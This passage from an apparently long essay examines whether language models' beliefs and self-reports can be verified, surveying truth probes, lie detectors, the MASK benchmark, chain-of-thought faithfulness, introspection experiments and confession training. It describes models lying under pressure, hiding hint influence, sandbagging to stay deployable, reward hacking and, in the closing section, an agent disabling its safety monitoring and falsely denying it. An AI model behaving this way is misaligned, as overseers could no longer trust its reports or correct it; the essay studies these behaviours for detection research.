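A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each one into a long list of numbers called activations. It recalculates these lists in a series of steps called layers, adding information from earlier tokens to each token's list. It uses the last token's list in the final layer to calculate how likely each possible next token is. No programmer decides what the activations stand for. They depend on the model's weights, which developers adjust in training,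 first until the model predicts text well and then until people rate its answers highly.

### The same three problems

Looking for beliefs in a language model raises the access, attribution and computational problems again, though research on this seems to have had little contact with research on agent communication languages. *G2CP* reviews FIPA's definitions and Singh's commitments as background to its own protocol for language-model agents. *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses speech-act categories to classify what such agents write while playing the deception game Among Us. *Verifiable Semantics for Agent-to-Agent Communication* (2026) uses two agents' observable behaviour to test whether they mean the same thing by a word. None of these papers examines what a sender's activations reveal.

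Access to a model's internal states now depends on who is checking. The traveller sees only the text. The developer can inspect everything inside the model, as can anyone who downloads a model with public weights. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, call this "perfect low-level access". A researcher with this access can also change a single activation and see how the answer changes, or restart the model with no memory of earlier questions. Singh's observer, who had only Avi's messages, could do none of this. An auditor may get partial access, and *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) uses lie detection as a case study of how much an auditor needs.

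The attribution problem remains for both the developer and the traveller, because neither has an agreed rule for inferring beliefs from activations. Levinstein and Herrmann wrote in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023) that the meaning of a model's internal numbers is opaque. They borrowed W. V. Quine's comparison to different bushes trimmed into identical elephants, with the twigs inside arranged differently. If models are like this, a rule that works for one may fail for another, even if both give the same answers.

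Researchers' candidate rules make part of the computational problem easier. They need only a short calculation on numbers the model has already produced, and they don't require the model to believe everything that follows from its beliefs. But a conformance test has to cover every message an agent could send, and that is harder with a language model. The model checkers for AgentSpeak could go through a few hundred thousand states one by one, whereas a prompt of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 can take about 10^94 forms. A tester can only sample these prompts, which gives an error rate instead of a proof.

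### How a probe works

The usual candidate for a rule is a probe, a simple classifier trained to read a property, such as the truth of a statement, from a model's activations. To build one, a researcher collects statements that are clearly true or clearly false, runs each through the model and saves the activation at the last word, a list of numbers that can contain information from the whole sentence. These numbers are the probe's only input.

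Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but suppose there are just two, and the probe computes its score by doubling the first and subtracting the second. A standard formula, 1/(1 + e^(−score)), turns the score into a probability that the statement is true. The statements below come from sets that Levinstein and Herrmann used, and one is slightly shortened. The numbers are invented.

| Statement | Label | Activation | Score | Probability |
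|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tripoli is a city in Libya | True | (2, 1) | 3 | 0.95 |
| Scandium has atomic number 21 | True | (1, −1) | 3 | 0.95 |
| Rome is the name of a country | False | (−1, 1) | −3 | 0.05 |
| The hyena has a freshwater habitat | False | (0, 2) | −2 | 0.12 |

The multipliers 2 and −1 come from training, which starts with arbitrary values and adjusts them until the outputs are close to 1 for true statements and 0 for false ones. The researcher then applies the trained probe to a new sentence. If the hotel's model tells a traveller "We have no double under 300 francs" and its activation for that sentence is (−1, 2), the score is −4 and the probability 0.02, so the probe classes the sentence as false.

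The probe may have found a pattern that predicts truth without being the model's own view of it, so the apparent lie may not be one. Levinstein and Herrmann compared this to a forecaster who relies on an uncle's stock tips. The uncle is always wrong, so the forecaster reverses every tip and does well. The forecasts use only information from the uncle, but he doesn't believe them, as anyone can see from the shares he buys.

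### Looking for truth without labels

A probe trained on labeled statements is also limited by how well people can label them. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to do without labels in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. They wanted a method that could recover the knowledge represented in a model even when its output is false and no human can tell.

They relied on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true. Take the question "Are cats mammals?" The researchers pair it once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No", and save the activation for each. They then subtract the average activation of all the "Yes" versions from each "Yes" version, and do the same for the "No" versions, so that the probe can't simply read off which word came last. Finally they train the probe to make two penalties small, where p⁺ and p⁻ are its probabilities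 for the two versions:

```
consistency penalty = (p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))²
confidence penalty  = (the smaller of p⁺ and p⁻)²
```

If the probe gives 0.9 to "Yes" and 0.2 to "No", the penalties are 0.01 and 0.04. If it gives 0.5 to both, the first penalty is 0 because the two values are consistent, but the second is 0.25. The second penalty therefore pushes the probe toward favoring one answer. Neither penalty depends on whether cats are mammals.

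Across ten sets of questions, this method was right 71.2 percent of the time on average, compared with 67.2 percent for the models' own answers after correcting for their bias towards one answer. A probe trained with labels reached 83.7 percent. Burns and colleagues also placed a series of wrongly answered questions before the real one. This cut the accuracy of one model's own answers from 80.4 to 70.9 percent, but the method's accuracy rose slightly, from 82.1 to 83.8 percent. The model's internal states seemed to contain more accurate information than its answers, and a test of sincerity would need to detect such a gap.

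The penalties don't determine which side of the probe means "true", so the researchers scored each probe both ways and kept the better result. Even an uninformative probe would therefore score at least 50 percent.

### The word "not"

Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt this method and another by Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell that used labels. They ran both on LLaMA 30b, an early open model from Meta. The probes trained with labels did well at first. After training on other subjects, they correctly classified 81 to 83 percent of statements about scientific facts, depending on the layer.

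Then the philosophers put "not" into the test sentences, as in "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Accuracy on scientific facts fell to between 37 and 41 percent. That is worse than guessing, but better than the roughly 18 percent a probe would have scored if "not" had no effect on its output. Adding the original facts and 550 negated sentences about companies to the training set raised accuracy on the negated facts only to between 53 and 60 percent.

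The method without labels scored between 50 and 57 percent, although its penalties were tiny. In the last layer, the probe gave sentences without a negation an average probability of 0.97 and negated ones 0.04, because it had learned to detect "not". Such a probe always gives confident, opposite answers to a sentence and its negation, so it satisfies both requirements without detecting truth. Subtracting the averages should have prevented this, but it didn't.

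A better correction might fix that fault, but Levinstein and Herrmann's deeper objection was that consistency alone can't distinguish truth from other properties. A probe that had found "true and commonly believed" instead of "true" would also be consistent, because the probability that a sentence has this property and the probability that it lacks it add up to one. Labels don't fully solve this either, because people can label only statements whose truth is settled, and most of those are also commonly believed, easy to look up and acceptable to say.

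*Truth is Universal* later addressed the failure on negations and reported a classifier that separated simple true and false statements with 94 percent accuracy. This suggests that the problem with "not" was a fault of the early probes rather than a limit on all probes. It doesn't answer the objection that a probe may be detecting some other property that usually goes along with truth.

### When is an internal state a belief?

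In 2024 the two philosophers proposed four criteria for calling something inside a model a belief.

Accuracy requires the probe's readings to be mostly true on questions where the model should know the answer, because otherwise beliefs wouldn't help explain why the model performs well. Coherence requires the readings to be consistent with each other. For example, "the hotel is north of the station" and "the station is south of the hotel" should get the same reading, and the negation of either should get the opposite one. Uniformity requires the same reading method to work across subjects, such as cities and numbers.

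The fourth criterion, use, requires the model to rely on the state when it produces its answer. To test this, a researcher has to change the state. In Herrmann and Levinstein's example, a model advises someone going out in the rain to take an umbrella. The researcher pushes the activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards the false side. If the model now recommends a newspaper instead, it was probably using the state as a belief. The uncle's reversed tips would fail this test, because he never acted on them.

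Their 2023 results for the probe with labels can be held against these criteria.

| Criterion | Result for the probe with labels | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 81 to 83 percent on scientific facts | Largely |
| Coherence | 37 to 41 percent once the facts contained "not" | No |
| Uniformity | 69 to 97 percent on subjects left out of training | Partly |
| Use | Readings alone can't establish this | Unknown |

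Anyone who had checked only accuracy, as Azaria and Mitchell did, would have concluded that the probe was reading beliefs.

Herrmann and Levinstein's criteria for belief give testers something to measure, which FIPA never did for its own notion of belief. But a model can meet the criteria to different degrees, and the criteria include no threshold for belief, so two laboratories could agree on every measurement and still disagree about whether the model believes anything. Herrmann and Levinstein also chose the criteria partly for their usefulness to people interpreting models. Their approach is therefore closer to that of Dennett, who treats beliefs as part of good explanations of behaviour, than to that of Wooldridge, whose definition of knowledge left nothing for the tester to decide.

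For the traveller, it matters most that a probe works across subjects. Nobody can label "the first hotel is better for a quiet weekend" as true or false, so a tester can read the agent's opinion only with a probe trained on other subjects. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) gives mixed evidence on whether such probes carry over. In Llama 3.3 70B, probes trained on any one of five types of truth worked on the other four. But they did badly on sycophantic lies, which tell users what they want to hear, and on prompts that asked for a dishonest speaker, where the true statement was the one that went against the user's expectations. Some of these probes may have been detecting what the user expected to hear.

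### From false statements to lies

A detector for the hotel market has to pick out lies, and some researchers train probes directly on dishonest behaviour. Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues built the best-known one, often called the Apollo probe, in 2025. They trained it on pairs in which a model completes the same fact, once when told to be honest and once when told to deceive. The probe averages its scores over a reply's tokens and flags the reply if the average exceeds a threshold. The researchers reported that it caught at least 96 percent of lies while wrongly flagging 1 percent of honest replies.

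In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) repeated this work at the UK's AI Security Institute. They could reproduce the figure only by copying an apparent discrepancy in the released code, which set the threshold using scores for individual tokens instead of whole replies. When they used whole replies, as described, detection on a set of role-playing lies fell from 96 to 73.2 percent.

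Even the original figure of 96 percent would cause problems for a market operator. If 10 of 1,000 messages are lies, roughly half of the messages a detector flags at that rate are honest. At the corrected rate, it catches about 7 of the lies and also flags about 10 honest messages, so more than half of its flags are wrong.

Cooney and colleagues then asked whether detectors that work when a prompt tells a model to lie also work when a model lies because of its training. For prompted lies, they used trivia questions that a model answered correctly under a neutral prompt, with 64 prompts that encouraged lying and 64 that encouraged honesty. For trained lies, they built 13 models with hidden behaviours. One kind of model had learned to treat every user as a woman and to deny knowing the user's gender. It used the feminine form when asked to translate "I went to the bakery" into French, but when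 asked directly, it said it had no information about the user's gender.

The table gives the median balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest replies cleared. Guessing scores 0.5.

| Detector | What it reads | Prompted lies | Trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | Activations during the reply | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | Activations at the "yes" or "no" after "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
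| Unrelated questions | How strongly the model leans to "yes" on 50 unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

The Apollo probe did poorly partly because of its threshold. Given one lie and one honest reply, it still scored the lie higher about 75 percent of the time, down from 91 percent. A tester who had examples of that model's lies could adjust the threshold, but a tester with a stranger's model has no such examples. Training doesn't fully explain the results either. When a prompt told an ordinary model to keep the same secret about gender, the Apollo probe was already at chance, while the Did-You-Lie probe scored 0.85. Training does therefore seem to have made the lie harder for the Did-You-Lie probe to detect.

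### Who checks the labels?

To score a lie detector, a tester must know which replies are lies, which requires knowing what the model believed. Cooney and colleagues acknowledged that this is circular, because establishing what a model believes is already a kind of lie detection. A model trained to say that the sky is green might be lying, but it might also have come to believe it, or have acquired a reflex with no belief behind it. The team examined seven families of models that earlier researchers had trained to deceive and found limited evidence that these models held the beliefs that their supposed lies contradicted.

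The experimenters' solution was to keep only replies in which the hidden belief appeared in the model's written reasoning before the answer. They also checked that the belief affected other tasks. The better of their two base models acted on the user's supposed gender in 78 percent of new situations where it mattered. This is better evidence than most earlier studies had, but filtering the replies this way selects for lies that at least one method can detect. A second language model that read the reasoning scored 0.82 on the trained lies, partly because the experimenters had chosen those lies by reading the same reasoning.

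Labels can also be wrong for simpler reasons. Liars' Bench, a 2025 collection of 72,863 lies and honest replies, includes multiple-choice questions about dangerous biology and computer security. If a model answers correctly in harmless contexts and wrongly in a harmful one, the collection labels the wrong answer a lie. When Cooney and colleagues had another model check Llama 3.3 70B's answers to these questions, its judgments conflicted with 34 percent of the labels on supposed lies, often, it seems, because the official answer was doubtful.

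Researchers have concluded that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes, though the detectors may still help as one tool among several. Testing whether an agent conforms to the language's semantics would require such confidence.

Later papers from 2026 partly support this and partly count against it. *The Geometry of Lies* (2026) notes that a probe can be nearly perfect on data like its training set and worse than chance elsewhere. Only a probe trained on Liars' Bench itself detected the lies in the part of that benchmark where models deny having hazardous knowledge. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) tests probes on this kind of lie and three others, including lies told in a game where the model tries to pass as human. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) runs eight earlier probes on replies in which a model plays a character who gets facts wrong, and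 reports failures. Role-play makes the attribution problem worse, since a model that speaks as a believer in a flat earth may be lying, acting, or, as Cooney and colleagues allowed, sincerely adopting the belief for the length of the conversation.

The most encouraging result comes from training probes on far more varied lies. *Telling FIBS* (2026) used 163,016 transcripts from 28 families, including deception games, pressure to lie and conversations in which the assistant had already behaved badly. It concludes that its probes detect sabotage effectively and catch deception that the model never puts into words. Varied training data should make it harder for a probe to succeed by detecting an accidental feature of one data set. But the traveller doesn't know how the hotel's agent came to lie, and so can't tell whether the 28 families are enough to cover it.

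A detector of false statements can also miss deception that uses only true ones. Berger (2026) showed in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* that some models reliably deceive with statements that are misleading but not false. The hotel's agent could write "Doubles under 300 usually sell out by Wednesday", which is true but leads the traveller to conclude that none are left. This message would also satisfy FIPA's sincerity condition, because the agent believes what it wrote.

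### Comparing two answers

Researchers can also test a model's honesty without examining its activations. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) compares what a model says under pressure with what it says without pressure. Anyone who can send the model questions can use this test.

Each of MASK's 1,500 examples concerns a proposition, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5 percent. One prompt gives the model a reason to deny it, perhaps by asking for a press statement that would benefit from a lower figure. In a fresh conversation, the tester asks neutrally about the poverty rate three times, and adds two related questions if the proposition is yes-or-no. If the neutral answers agree, MASK counts them as the model's belief. Another language model then identifies the position taken in the pressured statement. If that position differs from the belief, MASK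 counts the statement as a lie. The true figure, 11.4 percent, is used only to measure accuracy, so a model that is honestly wrong about poverty doesn't count as lying. Unlike Wooldridge's rule, MASK therefore distinguishes lying from being mistaken.

In early 2025, Grok 2 lied in 63 percent of cases, GPT-4o in 44.5 percent and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 26.6 percent. Models trained with more computing power were more accurate but, if anything, less honest.

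The neutral answer is also just text the model wrote. Like Singh's exception, MASK relies on a contradiction, which shows at most that one of the two statements was insincere. MASK identifies which one by assuming that models are sincere when they have no obvious reason to lie. This is plausible for poverty statistics, but it would fail for Cooney and colleagues' model with the secret about gender, which denies its knowledge whenever anyone asks directly. If its denials were consistent, MASK would record them as its belief and classify the model as honest. If the related questions exposed an inconsistency, MASK would record "no belief", which doesn't count as lying either.

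Ren and colleagues checked MASK's verdicts in two ways. They labelled 150 examples by hand, and their labels agreed with the automatic ones 86.4 percent of the time. They also asked GPT-4o, outside the pressured role, whether its previous answer had been honest, and its replies matched MASK's verdicts in 83.6 percent of clear cases. The first check tests whether the text was interpreted correctly. The second compares the model's statements with another statement by the same model, so it can't establish that the neutral answers were sincere. The neutral answer is therefore better evidence of belief than the pressured one, but nobody has verified it in the sense that FIPA's standard required.

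One category of MASK, which makes up 27 percent of its private test set, resembles the hotel's case and avoids part of this difficulty. The instructions give the model certain facts and encourage it to tell the user something else. The tester takes the belief from the instructions, so the tester doesn't need to ask neutral questions. An entry for a room at 280 francs would work the same way. But the tester has to see the instructions, and in the market only the hotel has them.

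Scores have risen a great deal since 2025. Scale Labs' undated *MASK* leaderboard, which uses the private set of 500 examples, lists a best honesty score of about 96 percent. Claude Sonnet 4 scores 95 percent in its reasoning mode, and Gemini 2.0 Flash scores 49 percent. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, which reproduces charts from Anthropic's report on its model Mythos Preview, gives 95.4 percent for that model and 90.3 percent for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6. These scores count every response that isn't a lie as honest, including evasive replies and cases where the model had no consistent belief. According to Scale Labs, these two kinds of response make up about 25 to 35 percent of the total across models, so a model that scores 96 percent may have openly stated its belief in only 61 to 71 percent of cases.

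Newer models haven't always been more honest, either. Anthropic describes its later model Mythos 5.1 as less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models, because it more often follows instructions to assert claims "it knows to be false". A hotel that tells its agent to deny having cheap rooms is giving such an instruction.

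## Can a language model's reports about itself be verified?

A traveller who distrusts the hotel's agent could ask it whether it believed what it wrote about the rooms. Under FIPA's axiom that agents are always right about their own attitudes, a sincere answer would have to be correct. For a language model, the axiom is a hypothesis that the model both recognizes every attitude it has and never attributes to itself one it lacks.

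Even if both halves hold, the traveller may get a false answer, since a model that knows its own beliefs can lie about them. FIPA's axiom assumes that an agent is never mistaken about its own attitudes, but when a model's report about its attitudes is wrong, the tester has to find out whether the model was mistaken or insincere.

### Planting a hint

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. It reads like an account of how the model reached its answer, and it is faithful to the degree that it reflects what produced that answer. Researchers can't easily compare the text with the computation inside the model, so they usually look for inconsistencies in what the model writes, as *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) explains. For example, a model may write an argument for "yes" on each of two questions that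 can't both have that answer.

A more controlled test adds a cause that the researcher knows about. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran it on 12 reasoning models with public weights, using 498 multiple-choice questions:

1. The model answers a question without any hint and chooses, say, B.
2. The researcher asks the same question again, adding a hint that favours a wrong answer, say C. One hint claims that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C.
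3. If the model now chooses C, the researcher counts the hint as having influenced it. If it stays with B or moves to D, the run doesn't count.
4. A judge, usually another language model, reads the chain of thought and decides whether it acknowledges the hint.

The design comes from *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen and colleagues, 2025), which tested two models. According to Young, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25 percent of the cases where it had changed the model's answer, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39 percent. Chen and colleagues also studied training that rewards a model for its final answers. When this training led models to exploit hints more often, the models still mentioned doing so less than 2 percent of the time.

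The 12 models in the 2026 test, which again included DeepSeek-R1, did better, with rates from 39.7 to 89.9 percent. But the figures depend heavily on how the reasoning is judged. Young had the same 10,276 influenced responses judged twice, once by the model Claude Sonnet 4 and once by a method that searched for telltale phrases and sent unclear cases to a panel of three models.

| What the hint said | Answers it changed | Acknowledged, by the single judge | Acknowledged, by phrases and panel |
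|---|---|---|---|
| You chose C in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor believes it is C | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's data list C as the key | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects C | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone broke into the answer key and found C | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |
| All five | 10,276 | 69.7% | 82.6% |

The gap is so wide for the professor's opinion because the two methods use different criteria for acknowledging a hint. The phrase search passes any reasoning that mentions what the professor believes, while the single judge has to decide whether the reasoning depends on the hint. If a model writes "The professor says C, but let me work it out myself" and then finds a weak argument for C, its reasoning passes the search, but the judge may well fail it. This is a small version of the attribution problem, since two competent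 testers can read the same text and disagree about whether it acknowledges the hint.

The higher rates in the newer test are only weak evidence that models have become more candid since 2025. DeepSeek-R1's rate was 74.8 percent in that test and 39 percent in the older one. Young says the likely reasons for the difference are more explicit hints, possible updates to the model, and a broader definition of acknowledgement.

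Some of the unacknowledged cases may not be failures, because an answer can change to C by chance. In a sixth condition, the experiment moved the target answer to first place without adding any text, and 186 answers still changed to it. If 186 of the 650 changes in the table's first row were also accidental, and none of those chains of thought mentioned the hint, then the models acknowledged about half of the real influences instead of 35.5 percent.

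The traveller usually sees only the final answer, which is less informative than the chain of thought. A rough keyword count found signs of the hint in about 87.5 percent of the chains of thought but only 28.6 percent of the final answers. For OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 percent and zero. Young suggests that models recognise the influence and suppress it in their answers. The keyword count doesn't seem enough to show this, because the prompt asked only for a choice between four options, so there was little reason for the answer to mention the hint.

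### What a missing hint means

FIPA's axiom covers an agent's beliefs, desires, intentions and uncertainties, but not the causes of its beliefs. A model could be right about every attitude it has and still not know that the professor's opinion changed its answer. The hint test therefore gives evidence about a broader kind of self-knowledge than the axiom covers.

Leaving out the hint isn't necessarily insincere either. FIPA's sincerity condition applies to what an agent sends, so the model breaks it only if it presents some other consideration as its reason and doesn't believe that this was the reason. The test can't establish what the model believes, because a model that hides the hint and a model that is unaware of its effect can write the same chain of thought.

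Whether a model mentions a hint may also depend on the kind of hint. In a study by Cornish and Rogers that Young describes, DeepSeek-R1 solved 445 logic puzzles and acknowledged 94.6 percent of harmful hints but fewer than 2 percent of helpful ones, possibly because a harmful hint conflicts with the rest of the reasoning and the model has to deal with it in writing, whereas a helpful one fits in unnoticed.

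*Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) cites Parcalabescu and Frank's objection that existing tests of faithfulness measure whether a model's outputs are consistent, not how the model works internally. This seems right, and it limits what the hint test can show. If a model chooses B without the hint and C with it, but explains C entirely by the chemistry of the question, the test can show that the explanation is incomplete. But a mention of the hint doesn't confirm that the model can identify what changed its answer, since it may mention the hint just because the hint is in the prompt.

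### Reasoning that models don't write down

A chain of thought can also mislead because the model did part of its reasoning without writing it down. Wang, Low and colleagues at OpenAI (*What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, 2026) studied what makes this more likely. They measured how capable models are without any written reasoning, and how well models can control what their written reasoning contains. Models that had become better at predicting text in their initial training were better at unwritten reasoning, and some architecture changes also improved this ability. Later reinforcement learning, and training on text written by models, could increase models' control over their written reasoning.

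A model that can reason without writing may leave a decisive step out of an otherwise honest chain of thought. One that can control its chain of thought may write it for whoever is reading, which makes it no better as evidence than any other message. Wang and colleagues call their measures imperfect proxies but conclude that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their reasoning. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) likewise reports that several of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, judging by the institute's pre-release tests.

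A model's chain of thought can help catch misbehaviour even if it is an incomplete report. In *Monitoring Monitorability*, monitors that read the chain of thought outperformed monitors that saw only the model's actions.

Developers can make a model's reasoning less revealing by training on it. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the safety card for Google's Gemini 4 Argon on a small training run of this kind, which concerned reward hacks, or solutions that earn a high score without doing the task as intended. The share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention rose from 11.2 percent at the start of the run to 36.4 percent by the end. In a comparable run that did not train on the reasoning, this share stayed roughly constant.

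Training can also make a model's reasoning easier to monitor. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, rewarded chains of thought that made the model's own output easier to predict. The method needs no labels and no monitor. It helped in three models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor, for instance because of training against a monitor, and it made reasoning and output more consistent. But this consistency is again between two pieces of text. If a model chose C because of the professor and then wrote an argument for C that didn't mention the professor, the argument would still predict its answer very well.

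### Inserting a known concept

The hint test controls a model's input, whereas Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, controlled part of a model's internal state.

Lindsey recorded a Claude model's activations just before it replied to "Tell me about dust", then subtracted its average activations for the same request with other words in place of "dust". The result is a pattern for "dust", and adding it to the activations during another conversation pushes the model towards the idea of dust. Lindsey did this with 50 words. He told the model that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into it, then asked whether it detected one and what it was about.

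A response counted as a success only if the model answered yes, named the right concept, wrote coherently, and reported the injection before using the word itself. The last condition matters because a model that has already written "dust" for no reason could infer from its own text that something is wrong, as any reader could. In one such reply, the model first denied any injected thought, then described its state as its "typical amphitheaters", and only then reported that something was odd.

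At the best injection strength and location, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20 percent of trials. In 100 control trials with nothing injected, neither it nor any other released model in the study gave a false alarm. These two rates correspond roughly to the halves of FIPA's axiom. A model that detected all its own states would have a hit rate of 100 percent, and one that never reported a state it didn't have would have a false-alarm rate of zero. Opus 4.1 fell far short of the first standard and came close to the second, though zero false alarms in 100 trials is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3 percent.

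A "yes" in such reports is therefore much more reliable than a "no". In 100 trials with an injection and 100 without, with every failure counted as a denial, the model would answer yes 20 times and be right each time. It would answer no 180 times and be wrong in 80 of them, so its denials would be right only 56 percent of the time.

Lindsey tested whether the injected patterns simply make the model say yes. He injected the same patterns while asking unrelated questions to which the answer was no, and found no increase in yes answers. Results also depend on how a model is trained after its initial training. Some versions trained not to refuse requests had high false-alarm rates, often claiming to detect "apple" or "elephant" when no pattern had been injected. Models without any such later training did no better than chance.

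The wording of the question also matters. When the prompt didn't mention injections and only asked whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, an injection raised the share of yes answers from 20 to 42 percent, but only 2 of the 50 replies suggested awareness of the injected concept. A tester who relied on the yes answers would have rated the model much more highly.

A later study, *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), tells the model that half the trials are controls and scores noticing an injection separately from naming it. The distinction is useful because a model can get one right and the other wrong. In Lindsey's experiments, strong random patterns triggered detections in 9 of 100 trials. The models also named words for these patterns, but a random pattern has no known meaning, so nobody could check whether the words were right.

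### Why an inserted state is easier to check

No agreed rule determines whether Avi believes that it is raining, so a tester has nothing to compare Avi's report with. A tester who injects the pattern for the concept "dust" into a model knows that the pattern was present in those trials and absent from the control trials. The tester can also run the same prompt with and without the pattern. If the reports differ systematically, the pattern must be the cause. MASK treated a model's neutral answers as its beliefs but had no such check on them.

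Lindsey calls the causal link between a state and a report of it "grounding" and requires it in addition to accuracy. A model that describes itself as a transformer-based language model is accurate, but it may write this only because it was trained to, in which case it would write the same thing whatever was happening inside it. FIPA's axiom requires only accuracy. Grounding matters more for verification because a report that doesn't depend on a state can't be evidence of it.

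However, the experiment avoids the question of what counts as a belief by testing reports about something simpler, since a pattern for "dust" is not a belief that there is dust anywhere. As Lindsey acknowledges, it also puts the model in a situation that never arises in ordinary use. The 20 percent figure is therefore not an estimate of how often a model is right about its ordinary beliefs, and the true rate could be higher or lower.

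Another experiment bears more directly on intentions. Lindsey put an out-of-place word, "bread", into Opus 4.1's reply and asked about it afterwards. Normally the model said the word was an accident. When Lindsey also added the pattern for "bread" to the activations from before the reply, the model accepted the word as its own choice. So the model seems to check its earlier internal state before it claims an intention. But Lindsey had chosen the word in both cases. Whether the model's claim was false depends on whether the added pattern amounted to an intention to write "bread", so the tester still faces the attribution problem.

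The models could also change their internal states on request. When told to think about aquariums while writing an unrelated sentence, they represented the concept internally. The representation was weaker when they were told *not* to think about aquariums, but still stronger than usual. This makes it harder to check a model's reports against its activations, because the activations depend partly on what somebody has told the model to think about.

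### Training a model to confess

A developer can also try to train a model to report on itself honestly. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an early attempt with a version of GPT-5 Thinking. After the model has answered a user, a system message asks it for a "confession" that lists the instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether it did, and mentions any doubts. Another model scores the confession only for honesty, and that score doesn't affect the reward for the answer, so a model that cheated can keep the reward it got by cheating and get more by admitting it.

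In one example, a user asks for a letter whose sentences alternate between 12 and 18 words. The model can't reliably count words, so it writes "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, which could fool a careless grader. In its confession, it reports that it didn't meet the requirement and that the first sentence doesn't appear to have 12 words.

The model that scores the confession doesn't have the correct answer to compare it with. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, argue that honesty should still be the easiest way to score well. If a false confession fools the scoring model half the time, for example, an honest one scores better as long as the model accepts it more often than that. This should be easy because an admission points to one specific fault, while checking a claim that an answer has no faults requires looking for all of them.

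OpenAI tested the argument by using a weak model, bad at counting words, to score both answers and confessions. During training, the weak model increasingly gave high scores to bad answers. The confessions became more accurate, and eventually disclosed nearly every failure.

Averaged over OpenAI's tests, the probability that the model broke its instructions and then didn't confess was 4.4 percent. As worded, this is a share of all responses, so the share of violations that went unconfessed depends on how often the model broke its instructions. That share would be about 9 percent if the model broke them in half of its responses, and 44 percent if it broke them in a tenth.

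The scoring is reliable when the fault is visible in the transcript, as it is with the word counts, but much less reliable on why the model did something. In one set of tests for sandbagging, which means doing badly on purpose, the model learned from its instructions that scoring above 50 percent would prevent its deployment. Barak and colleagues found that in most cases counted as failures to confess, the model admitted giving wrong answers but didn't explicitly say it had done so to stay below the limit. A scorer can check that the answers were wrong, but can at best judge whether the model's account of its intention is plausible.

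OpenAI also reports that when confessions failed, the model was usually "genuinely confused" rather than trying to mislead anyone. FIPA's logic allows for this, since an agent that fails to notice a miscounted sentence is wrong about the sentence, not about its own beliefs. But sorting the failures into confusion and deceit requires knowing what the model believed, which can't be determined from the confession's score.

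It is also unclear whether confessing involves introspection, since the model can reread its own answer and find the faults in it, as an outsider could. Barak and colleagues note that the model also has access to its activations from writing the answer, and they want to know whether models confess more accurately about their own transcripts than about another model's. If they don't, there is little reason to think the activations help. On tests of whether a hint or bias had influenced an answer, a monitor that read the confession often did worse than one that read the chain of thought.

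Confessions would not help the traveller much, because the hotel controls the system messages and so decides whether to request one. If the hotel told its agent to deny having cheap rooms, the agent was following instructions when it lied, and it would have something to confess only if it also recognised a duty to be honest with the traveller.

### A false denial

ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (October 2026) reported OpenAI's account of an agent that had weakened the company's safety monitoring and then falsely told the user that it had not.

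The denial was about an action, so a reliable log of the agent's actions is enough to refute it. Nobody has to decide what the agent believed, or whether it believes anything. Under Singh's objective commitment, the agent was in breach as soon as it sent the message.

Such a log does not establish whether the report was sincere, because it fits several explanations. The agent may have known what it had done and lied about it. It may have lost track of an earlier step, or thought the user was asking about a different part of the system. It may also have written a sentence typical of reports on finished work, without having any belief on the subject. Unlike the traveller, OpenAI has access to the model's internal states, but it still said that it had no "satisfying explanation" for the behaviour.

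Asking the agent again wouldn't settle this. If it now admitted weakening the monitoring, its admission would match the log. But the log doesn't record what the agent believed, so it couldn't be used to verify a further claim that the agent had known this all along.
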